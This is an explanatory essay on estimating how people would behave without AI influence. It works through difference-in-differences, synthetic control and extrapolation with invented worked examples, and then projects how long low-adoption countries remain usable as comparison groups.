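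The choice of comparison group can greatly change the result. In a 2001 study by Esther Duflo of how schooling affects earnings, schooling had also increased substantially in the comparison group. When de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille re-examined the study with a new comparison group whose schooling had not changed, the same ratio was twice as large.

The calculation also needs an old record free of AI influence. A record from 2022 would not work for recommender systems, because they were already influencing people by then. Even estimating the effect of further exposure to them would be harder. According to *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020), when groups are partly treated from the start, only groups whose treated share stays constant can serve as controls, and there may be no such groups.

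### Errors in measured exposure

The corrected level can also be written as:

uninfluenced level = target's current level − (difference in changes) ÷ (1 − r)

Here r is the comparison group's exposure divided by the target's, which is one sixth in the example. The formula has the same form as the correction for Italians who kept access to ChatGPT during the ban.

The two exposures affect the estimated uninfluenced level only through their ratio, so an error that inflates both in the same proportion doesn't change it. If Microsoft's allowance for phones had doubled both countries' figures, the true exposures would be 30% and 5%. The effect of full exposure would then be 32 points instead of 16, but the uninfluenced level would still be 52.4%.

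An error in one country's exposure does change the level. Suppose that spillover, which surveys of AI use do not measure, gives the comparison country as much AI influence as 30% exposure would. The difference in exposure between the countries falls to 0.3, so e rises to 26.7 points. AI then accounts for an 8-point rise in the comparison country, but the share there rose by only 4 points. Drift must therefore have been −4 points, which makes the uninfluenced level 46%.

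However, spillover strong enough to add 20 points in the comparison country would probably affect the target country too. If exposure there is really 80%, the uninfluenced level is 49.2%. So correcting only the comparison group can overstate the problem.

### Unequal drift

The corrected level is also sensitive to differences in drift. If the target country drifted by 2 points more than the comparison country, the equations become 12 = d + 2 + 0.6e and 4 = d + 0.1e, where d is now the comparison country's drift. The solution is e = 12 and d = 2.8, so the target drifted by 4.8 points. If the target instead drifted by 2 points less than the comparison country, its drift was zero.

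| Assumption | Drift in the target | Effect of full exposure | Uninfluenced level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift (old record) | 0 | 20 | 50% |
| Comparison country unexposed (simple estimate) | 4 | 13.3 | 54% |
| Equal drift, exposure of 60% and 10% | 2.4 | 16 | 52.4% |
| Target drifted 2 points more | 4.8 | 12 | 54.8% |
| Target drifted 2 points less | 0 | 20 | 50% |
| Exposure of 60% and 30% | −4 | 26.7 | 46% |
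| Exposure of 80% and 30% | −0.8 | 16 | 49.2% |

A 2-point difference in drift moves the corrected level by 2.4 points, because the correction multiplies the error by 1 ÷ (1 − r), or 1.2. With exposures of 60% and 30%, the correction would double the error. In the extreme case, the data can't establish that exposure rose more in one group than in the other. Picchetti (2026) shows in *Design-Based Inference for Fuzzy Difference-in-Differences* that the confidence set for the ratio is then unbounded, so the study puts no limit on how large the effect might be.

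The finding that AI raised the share at all is much more secure, because drift in the two countries would have to differ by 8 points to explain the whole difference between their changes. Picchetti calls this threshold a breakdown value.

The correction also increases random error. If each of the four percentages comes from a separate random sample of 2,500 people, each has a standard error of about 1 point. The standard error is therefore about 1 point for the old record used as an estimate, 1.7 for the simple estimate and 2.1 for the corrected one, even if the exposures are known exactly. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected level runs from about 48% to 56%, which includes both of the other estimates. A researcher would need much larger samples to tell the three apart.

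### Choosing between an old record and a comparison group

The old record is wrong by the amount the target group has drifted. The simple estimate removes that error but adds error from unequal drift between the groups and from AI influence left in the comparison group. Using a comparison group is therefore better than using the old record only when the added error is smaller than the target group's drift.

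With equal drift and exposures of 60% and 10%, the remaining influence is 1.6 points and drift is 2.4, so the simple estimate is closer to the truth than the old record. With exposures of 80% and 30%, the remaining influence is 4.8 points and drift is only 0.8, so the old record is much closer. Correcting for exposure removes the remaining influence if the exposures are right, but it magnifies any difference in drift.

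The researcher doesn't know the drift since 2022. But before chatbots, the actual level was free of their influence, so the researcher can test both sources against the actual level in that period. Suppose that in 2018, 46% of adults in the target country and 38% in the comparison country looked up their symptoms. The old record would then predict a 2022 level of 46% for the target country. The comparison group, which reached 40% in 2022, would predict 46 + (40 − 38) = 48%. The actual level was 50%, so the errors are 4 points and 2 points.

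This favours the comparison group, but it covers only one four-year period, which includes the pandemic. The test should cover several earlier periods of about the same length as the gap since 2022. It also can't measure remaining exposure, which didn't exist before chatbots, so the researcher has to estimate that separately.

If the target country had repeatedly drifted about 2 points further than the comparison country, 54.8% would be a better estimate than 52.4%. If the target country's behaviour had instead moved by only half a point in each earlier period, there would be almost nothing for a comparison group to correct. It would then be hard to find a better estimate than the old record, unless something unusual had happened since 2022.

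### Weighting several comparison groups

When no single comparison group has drifted like the target, a weighted average of several groups may have done so. Synthetic control uses such an average. The researcher chooses weights that make the average reproduce the target's past, then applies the same weights to the groups' behaviour today. The podcast study used this method to predict how often speakers would have said "delve" without AI influence.

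Add a second comparison country to the example, also with 10% exposure in 2026:

| | Target | First comparison country | Second comparison country | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 46% | 38% | 54% | 46% |
| 2022 | 50% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 2026 | 62% | 44% | 68% | 56% |

With equal weights, the synthetic control matches the target exactly in both earlier years and is 56% in 2026, before any correction for exposure. The target's actual figure is 6 points higher and its exposure is 0.5 higher, so the effect of full exposure is 12 points. Subtracting the 1.2 points of AI influence still in the synthetic control gives an uninfluenced level of 54.8%. The first country alone gave a lower estimate, 52.4%, because it had been changing more slowly than the target since before 2022.

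In *Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control*, Sun, Xie and Zhang (2026) require the weights on the comparison groups to sum to one, to reproduce the target group's average behaviour in every period before the treatment, and to remain valid afterwards. The number of comparison groups must also not exceed the number of periods, including the one after treatment. Otherwise many sets of weights would fit the past equally well and could give different answers for today. A researcher with surveys from 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2026 could therefore use at most four comparison groups.

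Sun and colleagues also propose an estimator that is valid if either parallel trends or the synthetic control condition holds, even if the researcher does not know which. It requires data on many individuals in each group. Arkhangelsky and Imbens advise against routinely using standard difference-in-differences regressions. They prefer methods that use weights or more flexible models of drift, but do not recommend any one method over the others.

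If the target country is rich and highly connected, the countries whose past most resembles its own are likely to be too, and so to have adopted AI quickly. Synthetic control will give these countries large weights if the weights are chosen only by the fit before 2022. If the second comparison country had 50% exposure, for example, the synthetic control's average exposure would be 30%, and the corrected level would be 62 − 6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 50%. Researchers should report this average exposure and exclude highly exposed countries before choosing the weights, even if the fit gets worse.

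### Extrapolating to zero exposure

With many groups, a researcher can instead plot each group's change since 2022 against its exposure and extend the trend to zero exposure. The change at that point estimates drift. The corrected level of 52.4% came from the same kind of extrapolation, using a line through only two points.

Economists have long compared more exposed places with less exposed ones when every place had some exposure. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, give the example of a rise in the US federal minimum wage, which applied in every state. The economist David Card compared changes in teenage employment between states where many teenagers earned less than the new minimum and states where few did.

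But Callaway and colleagues show that such comparisons need stronger assumptions than they seem to. The ordinary parallel-trends assumption is enough if some groups are completely unexposed, but when every group is exposed, nobody's behaviour shows the drift directly. *Early life exposure to measles and later-life outcomes* (2023), a study of a vaccine's introduction, had no untreated group, so its researchers accept that they can't identify the effect of a given level of treatment compared with none.

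Comparing more exposed groups with less exposed ones can also mislead, because the groups might respond differently to the same exposure. People in one country may have adopted AI widely because it is especially useful to them, and it may change their behaviour more for the same reason. To rule this out, Callaway and colleagues assume "strong parallel trends", meaning that for every level of exposure, the average change all groups would have shown at that level equals the change in the groups that had it. Data from before 2022 can't test this assumption, because no group was exposed then and nobody could see how strongly each would respond.

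Even if strong parallel trends holds, the researcher can estimate only how behaviour changes between the levels of exposure found in the data. Extrapolating from the least exposed group to zero exposure requires an assumption about the shape of the relationship between exposure and behaviour. The table shows the results for the original two countries under three assumed shapes.

| How the effect grows with exposure | Estimated drift | Uninfluenced level | Predicted change at 30% exposure |
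|---|---|---|---|
| Fast at first, then more slowly (square root) | −1.5 | 48.5% | +8.0 |
| In proportion | +2.4 | 52.4% | +7.2 |
| Slowly at first, then faster (square) | +3.8 | 53.8% | +5.8 |

All three shapes fit the two countries perfectly. The effect could grow fast at first if a small number of users produce text that everyone reads, or slowly if people change a habit only once most of their friends have. A third country with 30% exposure would help the researcher choose between the shapes, but the predictions for that country differ by only about 2 points, and drift could easily differ by that much between countries. The researcher would need many groups, preferably including several with very little exposure.

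de Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues (2025), in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences in Heterogeneous Adoption Designs without Stayers*, use groups whose exposure is close to zero as the comparison group. Where there are none, they offer a range of possible effects, or a single estimate that depends on an assumed formula for how effects vary. The lowest national share of AI users in Microsoft's figures for early 2025, 4.6%, may be close enough to zero for a behaviour that AI affects weakly, provided that spillover is also small.

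### Checks to ask for

A reviewer should first ask to see the difference between the target and the comparison group in every available year before 2022. This difference should be roughly constant. In the example, the target went from 8 points above the first comparison country in 2018 to 10 points above it in 2022, so 52.4% may be too low.

Flat differences are reassuring, but Ishimaru (2026), in *Estimating Treatment Effects in Panel Data Without Parallel Trends*, points out that they don't guarantee that drift stayed equal afterwards. Ishimaru studied German workers who lost their jobs, using a method that allows for their earnings to have followed a different path from other workers' even without the job loss. Their estimated earnings loss nine years later was about half what standard difference-in-differences gave. The standard method had therefore overestimated what the workers would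 have earned if they had kept their jobs, which corresponds to the uninfluenced level here.

The next check is a placebo date. The researcher repeats the whole procedure as if AI had arrived in, say, 2018, and should get close to the level recorded in 2022. With synthetic control, the researcher must choose the weights using only data from before the placebo date. In the example, the 2022 figures helped to determine the weights, so the perfect match in 2022 between the target and the average of the two comparison countries doesn't test the method.

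A reviewer should also ask for the result with each comparison group left out in turn. In the example, the corrected level is 52.4% without the second country and 57.2% without the first. A wide gap is hard to avoid with only two groups, but if there are ten and leaving out one country moves the result by several points, that country needs investigating. It may have had a crisis of its own, as Iran did in the comparison of Wikipedia editions. Sun and colleagues note that researchers can test whether comparison groups share a trend and drop those that deviate. But researchers can't tell from the data which groups would have moved like the target, so they have to choose at least one based on what they know about the countries.

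Finally, the researcher should apply the method to an outcome that AI should not affect but that would reveal other changes. For looking up symptoms, one candidate is the share of people with a broken arm who see a doctor within a day. If this share fell by 5 points in the target country and stayed the same in the comparison country, access to doctors probably got worse in the target country. That would give people there a reason to look up their symptoms even without AI, so the estimate of 52.4% would again be too low. If the share did not change in either country, that would be evidence against unequal changes in access to doctors, but the check could not detect a health scare that sent people in one country to search engines.

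## How long a comparison group stays usable

Difference-in-differences, synthetic control and extrapolation to zero exposure all need at least one group that AI has barely reached. Such groups become scarcer as adoption spreads and may eventually disappear.

### When the last group adopts

Economists call it staggered adoption when groups take up a technology at different times and then keep it. A group that adopts late can serve for a while as a comparison for groups that adopted early. The table shows the share of adults who look up their symptoms in three invented regions, each of which goes from no exposure to full exposure in one step.

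| Year | Region A (adopts in 2023) | Region B (adopts in 2025) | Region C (adopts in 2027) | Unexposed regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50% | 40% | 30% | A, B, C |
| 2024 | 58% | 42% | 32% | B, C |
| 2026 | 64% | 50% | 35% | C |
| 2028 | 68% | 56% | 45% | None |

By 2024, the level had risen by 2 points in both regions B and C, so region A's uninfluenced level was 52%. In 2026, only region C was left as a comparison group. Its level had risen by 5 points since 2022, which puts the uninfluenced level at 55% in region A and 45% in region B.

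The calculation fails in 2028 because region C rose by 10 points after 2026, and nobody can say how much of that rise was drift. If none of it was, region A's uninfluenced level is still 55%, and if all of it was, the level is 65%. The data fit both answers equally well, and surveying more people would not help.

Callaway and Tsyawo (2023) note in *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* that once every group has adopted, no method that relies on a comparison group can recover the effect in later periods. Researchers therefore usually drop those periods. They also drop any group that was already exposed when the data began, because it has no record of unexposed behaviour. Many of today's young children will fall into such a group because they will have encountered chatbots before anyone first surveys them.

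Callaway and Tsyawo's own method uses the differences in timing to relax the parallel trends assumption, allowing for a hidden trait whose importance changes over time. In a study of income, for example, the trait might be ability. If employers start to pay more for ability, able people's incomes grow faster than others' even without any treatment. With one such trait, there are two unknowns at each date (the common drift and the trait's new importance), so the researcher needs two unexposed groups instead of one, and at least two earlier surveys. Needing a second unexposed group makes the comparison unusable sooner. In the example, the method could work for region A in 2024 if researchers had also surveyed the regions at some date before 2022, but it could not work in 2026, when only region C is unexposed.

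Countries adopt AI gradually, and a researcher can correct for some exposure in the comparison group, but the correction gets less reliable as that exposure rises. If 60% of the target group and 20% of the comparison group are exposed, the correction multiplies any error from unequal drift by 1 ÷ (1 − 20/60), or 1.5. The projections below treat a comparison group as usable until 20% of it is exposed. That limit is a judgement, and it would be too high for a behaviour that spreads easily from person to person.

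### How fast adoption is growing

Microsoft's estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI now cover four periods. The first three columns come from Microsoft and the last from Infobae.

| | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
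| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |

The apparent surge in growth in early 2026 may come from how the figures are dated, because the periods differ in length. If each figure describes the end of its period, the world share grew by 0.2 points a month in late 2025, 0.5 in the next quarter and 0.33 in the one after. If each describes the middle, the second and third figures are four and a half months apart, and monthly growth is 0.2 points, then 0.33, then 0.33. Microsoft's wording mostly suggests the end of the period, so the projections use that.

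Under linear growth, the share of a group that uses AI rises by the same number of percentage points every year. Under logistic growth, the share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, fastest halfway to a ceiling K, and slowly again near K. If p is the share of users, p ÷ (K − p) is multiplied by the same factor every year.

In Thailand, for example, Microsoft put the share at 9.1% in the first half of 2025. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that it was 13.4% a year later, in the second quarter of 2026. If the share keeps rising by 4.3 points a year, it will reach the 20% limit in about a year and a half. If it instead follows a logistic curve with a ceiling (K) of 100%, it will reach the limit in only 1.1 years. On that curve, p ÷ (K − p) grows by the same factor each year. It rose from 0.100 to 0.155, a factor of 1.55, and has to reach 0.25.

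| Group | Latest share | Passes 20%, linear | Logistic, ceiling of 100% | Logistic, ceiling of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South | 16.2% | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Thailand | 13.4% | 2028 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Uzbekistan | 7.2% | 2032 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Cambodia | 5.7% | 2035 | 2030 | 2032 |

The shares for Uzbekistan and Cambodia are for the first quarter of 2026, calculated from Microsoft's growth rates. The pattern of growth makes little difference for groups close to the limit, but for Cambodia, which had the lowest share of all in early 2025, it changes the estimate of how long the group stays usable by five years.

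Another year of data would not show whether growth is linear or logistic. By mid-2027, Uzbekistan would be at 9.6% under linear growth and 10.4% under logistic growth with a ceiling of 100%, a difference well within the error of the estimates. The ceiling is just as uncertain, and if it were below 20%, the country would never pass the limit.

The projected date also depends on which period's pace is used. The Global South would reach 20% in the spring of 2028 at the slowest pace in the table, that of late 2025, and in the spring of 2027 at the fastest.

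Microsoft's next report could matter more than any of this, because its wider coverage should raise China's figure, as ETN reports. China has a little under a quarter of the Global South's working-age population. If its figure rose from 16.4% to the 42.8% in China's own statistics for December 2025, the Global South average would rise to about 22%, past the limit, even if nobody had changed their behaviour. Researchers should therefore avoid joining the new figures to the old series unless Microsoft recalculates the earlier periods.

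Other measures give much higher levels. Exame's *IA generativa chega a 53% da população mundial em três anos* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index 2026 puts generative AI use at about 53% of the world's population. The same article gives 28.3% for the United States, which matches Microsoft's figure for late 2025, so the 53% and 28.3% figures almost certainly use different definitions. If 53% is closer to the truth, many countries that look usable are already past the limit.

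### Why a group can become unusable sooner

Projections of this kind count people who visit an AI service. A comparison group can lose its value while that count is still low, because AI also reaches people through search engines, office programs and other products they already had. Phone makers such as Samsung and HONOR now present AI features as standard, according to Reframed's *Microsoft says South Africa’s AI adoption is growing*. In a report on the United Kingdom, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says AI is causing a workforce rupture among British businesses*, Microsoft expects most of the productivity gains to come from this kind of routine use in business processes, public services and everyday work.

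Someone who buys a new phone or deals with a government office can be exposed this way without choosing to be. This exposure may also spread suddenly, because a software update can reach a whole country in a week, whereas people take up chatbots one at a time.

For some behaviours, adoption is already far above the national averages. Microsoft reports that GitHub recorded 83,000 pull requests associated with AI agents in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold rise. The share of people using AI grew by less than a fifth over roughly the same period. Uzbekistan may be a reasonable comparison for how people seek medical advice until about 2030, but researchers studying how programmers work without AI can't assume that programmers there are as little exposed to it as the general population.

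As adoption rises, surveys also include fewer non-users, which makes estimates of their behavior less precise. In a country where half of adults never use AI, a survey of 5,000 adults would include about 2,500 non-users, enough to estimate a share of around 50% with a standard error of 1 percentage point. At 95% adoption, the same survey would include only 250, the standard error would be more than 3 points, and selection bias would also be worse.

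### Slow adoption in poorer countries

Adoption is still slow in many poor countries, though, and the obstacles will not disappear quickly. In the Global South, about one in nine people has no electricity and only 65.7% use the internet, compared with 90.1% in the Global North. Blu Radio reports that the gap in AI use between the two has widened in every period, from 9.8 percentage points in early 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026.

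The correction for exposure depends on the ratio of the two shares, not on the difference between them. The Global South's share was 57% of the Global North's in early 2025 and 56% in mid-2026, so the South has become neither better nor worse as a comparison for the North, even though the gap has widened. At both dates the correction would multiply errors from unequal drift by about 2.3.

Most behavioural records come from people who are online, and the comparison is much weaker among them. Dividing each region's share of AI users by its share of people with internet access gives about 25% in the South and 32% in the North. The South's rate is then 77% of the North's, and the correction would multiply errors by more than four. Slow adoption therefore preserves good comparison groups mainly for researchers who are willing to interview people offline or can find a well-connected country with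 low AI use, such as Uzbekistan.

Free products may also speed up adoption. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers a free chatbot and publishes its models for anyone to run. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* finds that DeepSeek's adoption is strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, and says it is also spreading across Africa with the help of partners such as Huawei. DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times higher than elsewhere, according to The Decoder.

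OpenAI serves none of those first five countries. Between early 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia, compared with 18% worldwide. These shares started low, and Microsoft has little data for Russia and Iran, but the growth gives no sign that company restrictions are still keeping people away from AI.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) still gives only a regional average for many countries in sub-Saharan Africa, so researchers also can't make national projections for much of the region. Projecting when Uganda will pass 20%, for example, would require measuring its use directly more than once.

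### Whether new bans renew the supply

Governments still sometimes interrupt access to AI services. After several years of chatbot use, a ban can at best show how people behave when they have just lost access, and only if it removes most of their AI use. If 40% of a country's people use AI but only 5% rely solely on the banned service, a perfectly enforced ban lowers direct use only from 40% to 35%.

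On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had released R1, the model that made it famous, only ten days earlier. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT had removed by far the best-known chatbot, but this time Italians still had ChatGPT and its main American rivals. Other companies could also run DeepSeek's published models. The order is therefore close to useless for estimating how people behave without AI influence.

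In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to create sexualised images of real people without their consent. People in both countries could still use every other chatbot, so the blocks can't show how people write or study without AI. They might show whether people posted fewer altered images while Grok was unavailable, although other image generators still worked.

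China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, are more interesting because they cover a kind of use rather than a single product. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom human-like agents before the rules began (South China Morning Post, *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, 2026). If people lost a chatbot they treated as a friend, a researcher could study whether they turned to other people. The researcher would also need to check whether they confided in an ordinary assistant instead, which they could still do.

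When a company suspends one of its own models, it interrupts AI use even less, since customers can usually switch to another of its models or to a competitor's within minutes. A nationwide internet shutdown removes every online chatbot at once, but it also removes messaging, search and social media, so nobody could tell which loss had changed people's behaviour.

For the same reason, later bans are likely to be less informative than the one in 2023. People have more good substitutes each year and have had longer to form habits around them.

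### Recording low-exposure groups now

Researchers can still collect data from groups that will soon pass the limit, even if nobody has decided which question the data should answer. A useful record would include survey answers, samples of people's writing and speech, how much AI each person uses, and how many of the people close to them use it. Researchers would also need to collect this data in the likely target countries, in the same month and with the same questions.

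Such a record stays useful after the comparison group is gone. In the three-region example, no one can compute region A's uninfluenced level for 2028, but the 2026 estimate of 55% remains. Starting from that figure, a researcher in 2028 has to guess at two years of drift instead of six.

A country stays usable as a comparison group for longer if researchers follow the same people over time. Suppose a researcher recruits 5,000 non-users in Uzbekistan, where about 7% of working-age people use AI. If use rises to 20%, about one in seven of the original non-users will have started, leaving roughly 4,300 non-users. They would be somewhat less typical of the country than the original 5,000, and more of their friends would use AI, but the researcher could still observe their drift.

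The projections suggest that a survey in Thailand is urgent, because the country is well connected and its comparison group may stay usable for little more than a year. Cambodia's will probably last at least four years, so a survey there can come later. For programming and schoolwork, where AI use is spreading fastest, the best comparison groups may already be gone in most countries.

### Withholding AI at random

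When no unexposed group remains, researchers can create one. In a randomised holdout, a company withholds a feature from a random sample of its users. A search engine could leave AI-written answers out of the results for one user in a hundred. Because the sample is random, the two groups would have behaved alike on average without the feature, and the researcher does not need to assume parallel trends. The holdout should begin before the feature launches, so that the people in it have not formed habits around it. However, a holdout removes exposure to only one product, and only the company can run it.

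Outside researchers can pay people to stop using chatbots without waiting for a government ban. They can also pay people to give up all chatbots at once, and no recent ban has covered all of them. The best evidence that this is practical comes from social media.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and asked how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. About 61% would accept less than $102. The researchers randomly assigned these people either to be paid for deactivating or to carry on as usual, then checked their profiles and found that more than 90% complied.

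Deactivating Facebook for four weeks freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family, watched more television alone, knew less about the news, and held less polarised views on political issues. Several weeks after the payments ended, they still used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group, which is further evidence that losing access is different from never having had it.

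*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), a larger experiment by a team that included two of the same researchers, randomised about 35,000 users in the six weeks before that vote. This time the effect on polarisation was close to zero. The two elections and the samples differed in many ways. A single experiment evidently can't show how people would behave without a platform years later, so researchers would have to repeat any similar experiment on AI regularly.

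Paid abstention from AI would have further weaknesses. The Facebook study left out the 39% of users who wanted more than $102 to give up the platform, and they probably included many of those it had influenced most. Checking compliance would also be harder with AI, since chatbot accounts have no public profile and a participant could use a colleague's account. Researchers could ask participants to install monitoring software, but that would put off people who care about privacy. At $102 each, 2,500 abstainers would cost about $255,000, but nobody knows whether people would give up chatbots for so little, particularly if they need them for work.

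Abstainers also still live among users. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports that American college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. Giving up a platform alone is evidently a different experience from living where nobody uses it.

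For AI, the closest equivalent would be to randomise whole school classes or work teams, so that the people abstainers spend most time with also abstain. That would reduce spillover within each group, but it would require many groups and the agreement of nearly everyone in them. Schools would also have to consider whether pupils without AI were at a disadvantage in exams or applications. A fairer version, if researchers can still find classes that have not started using chatbots, would pay them to wait another term. Those classes would also behave more like people who have never had access.
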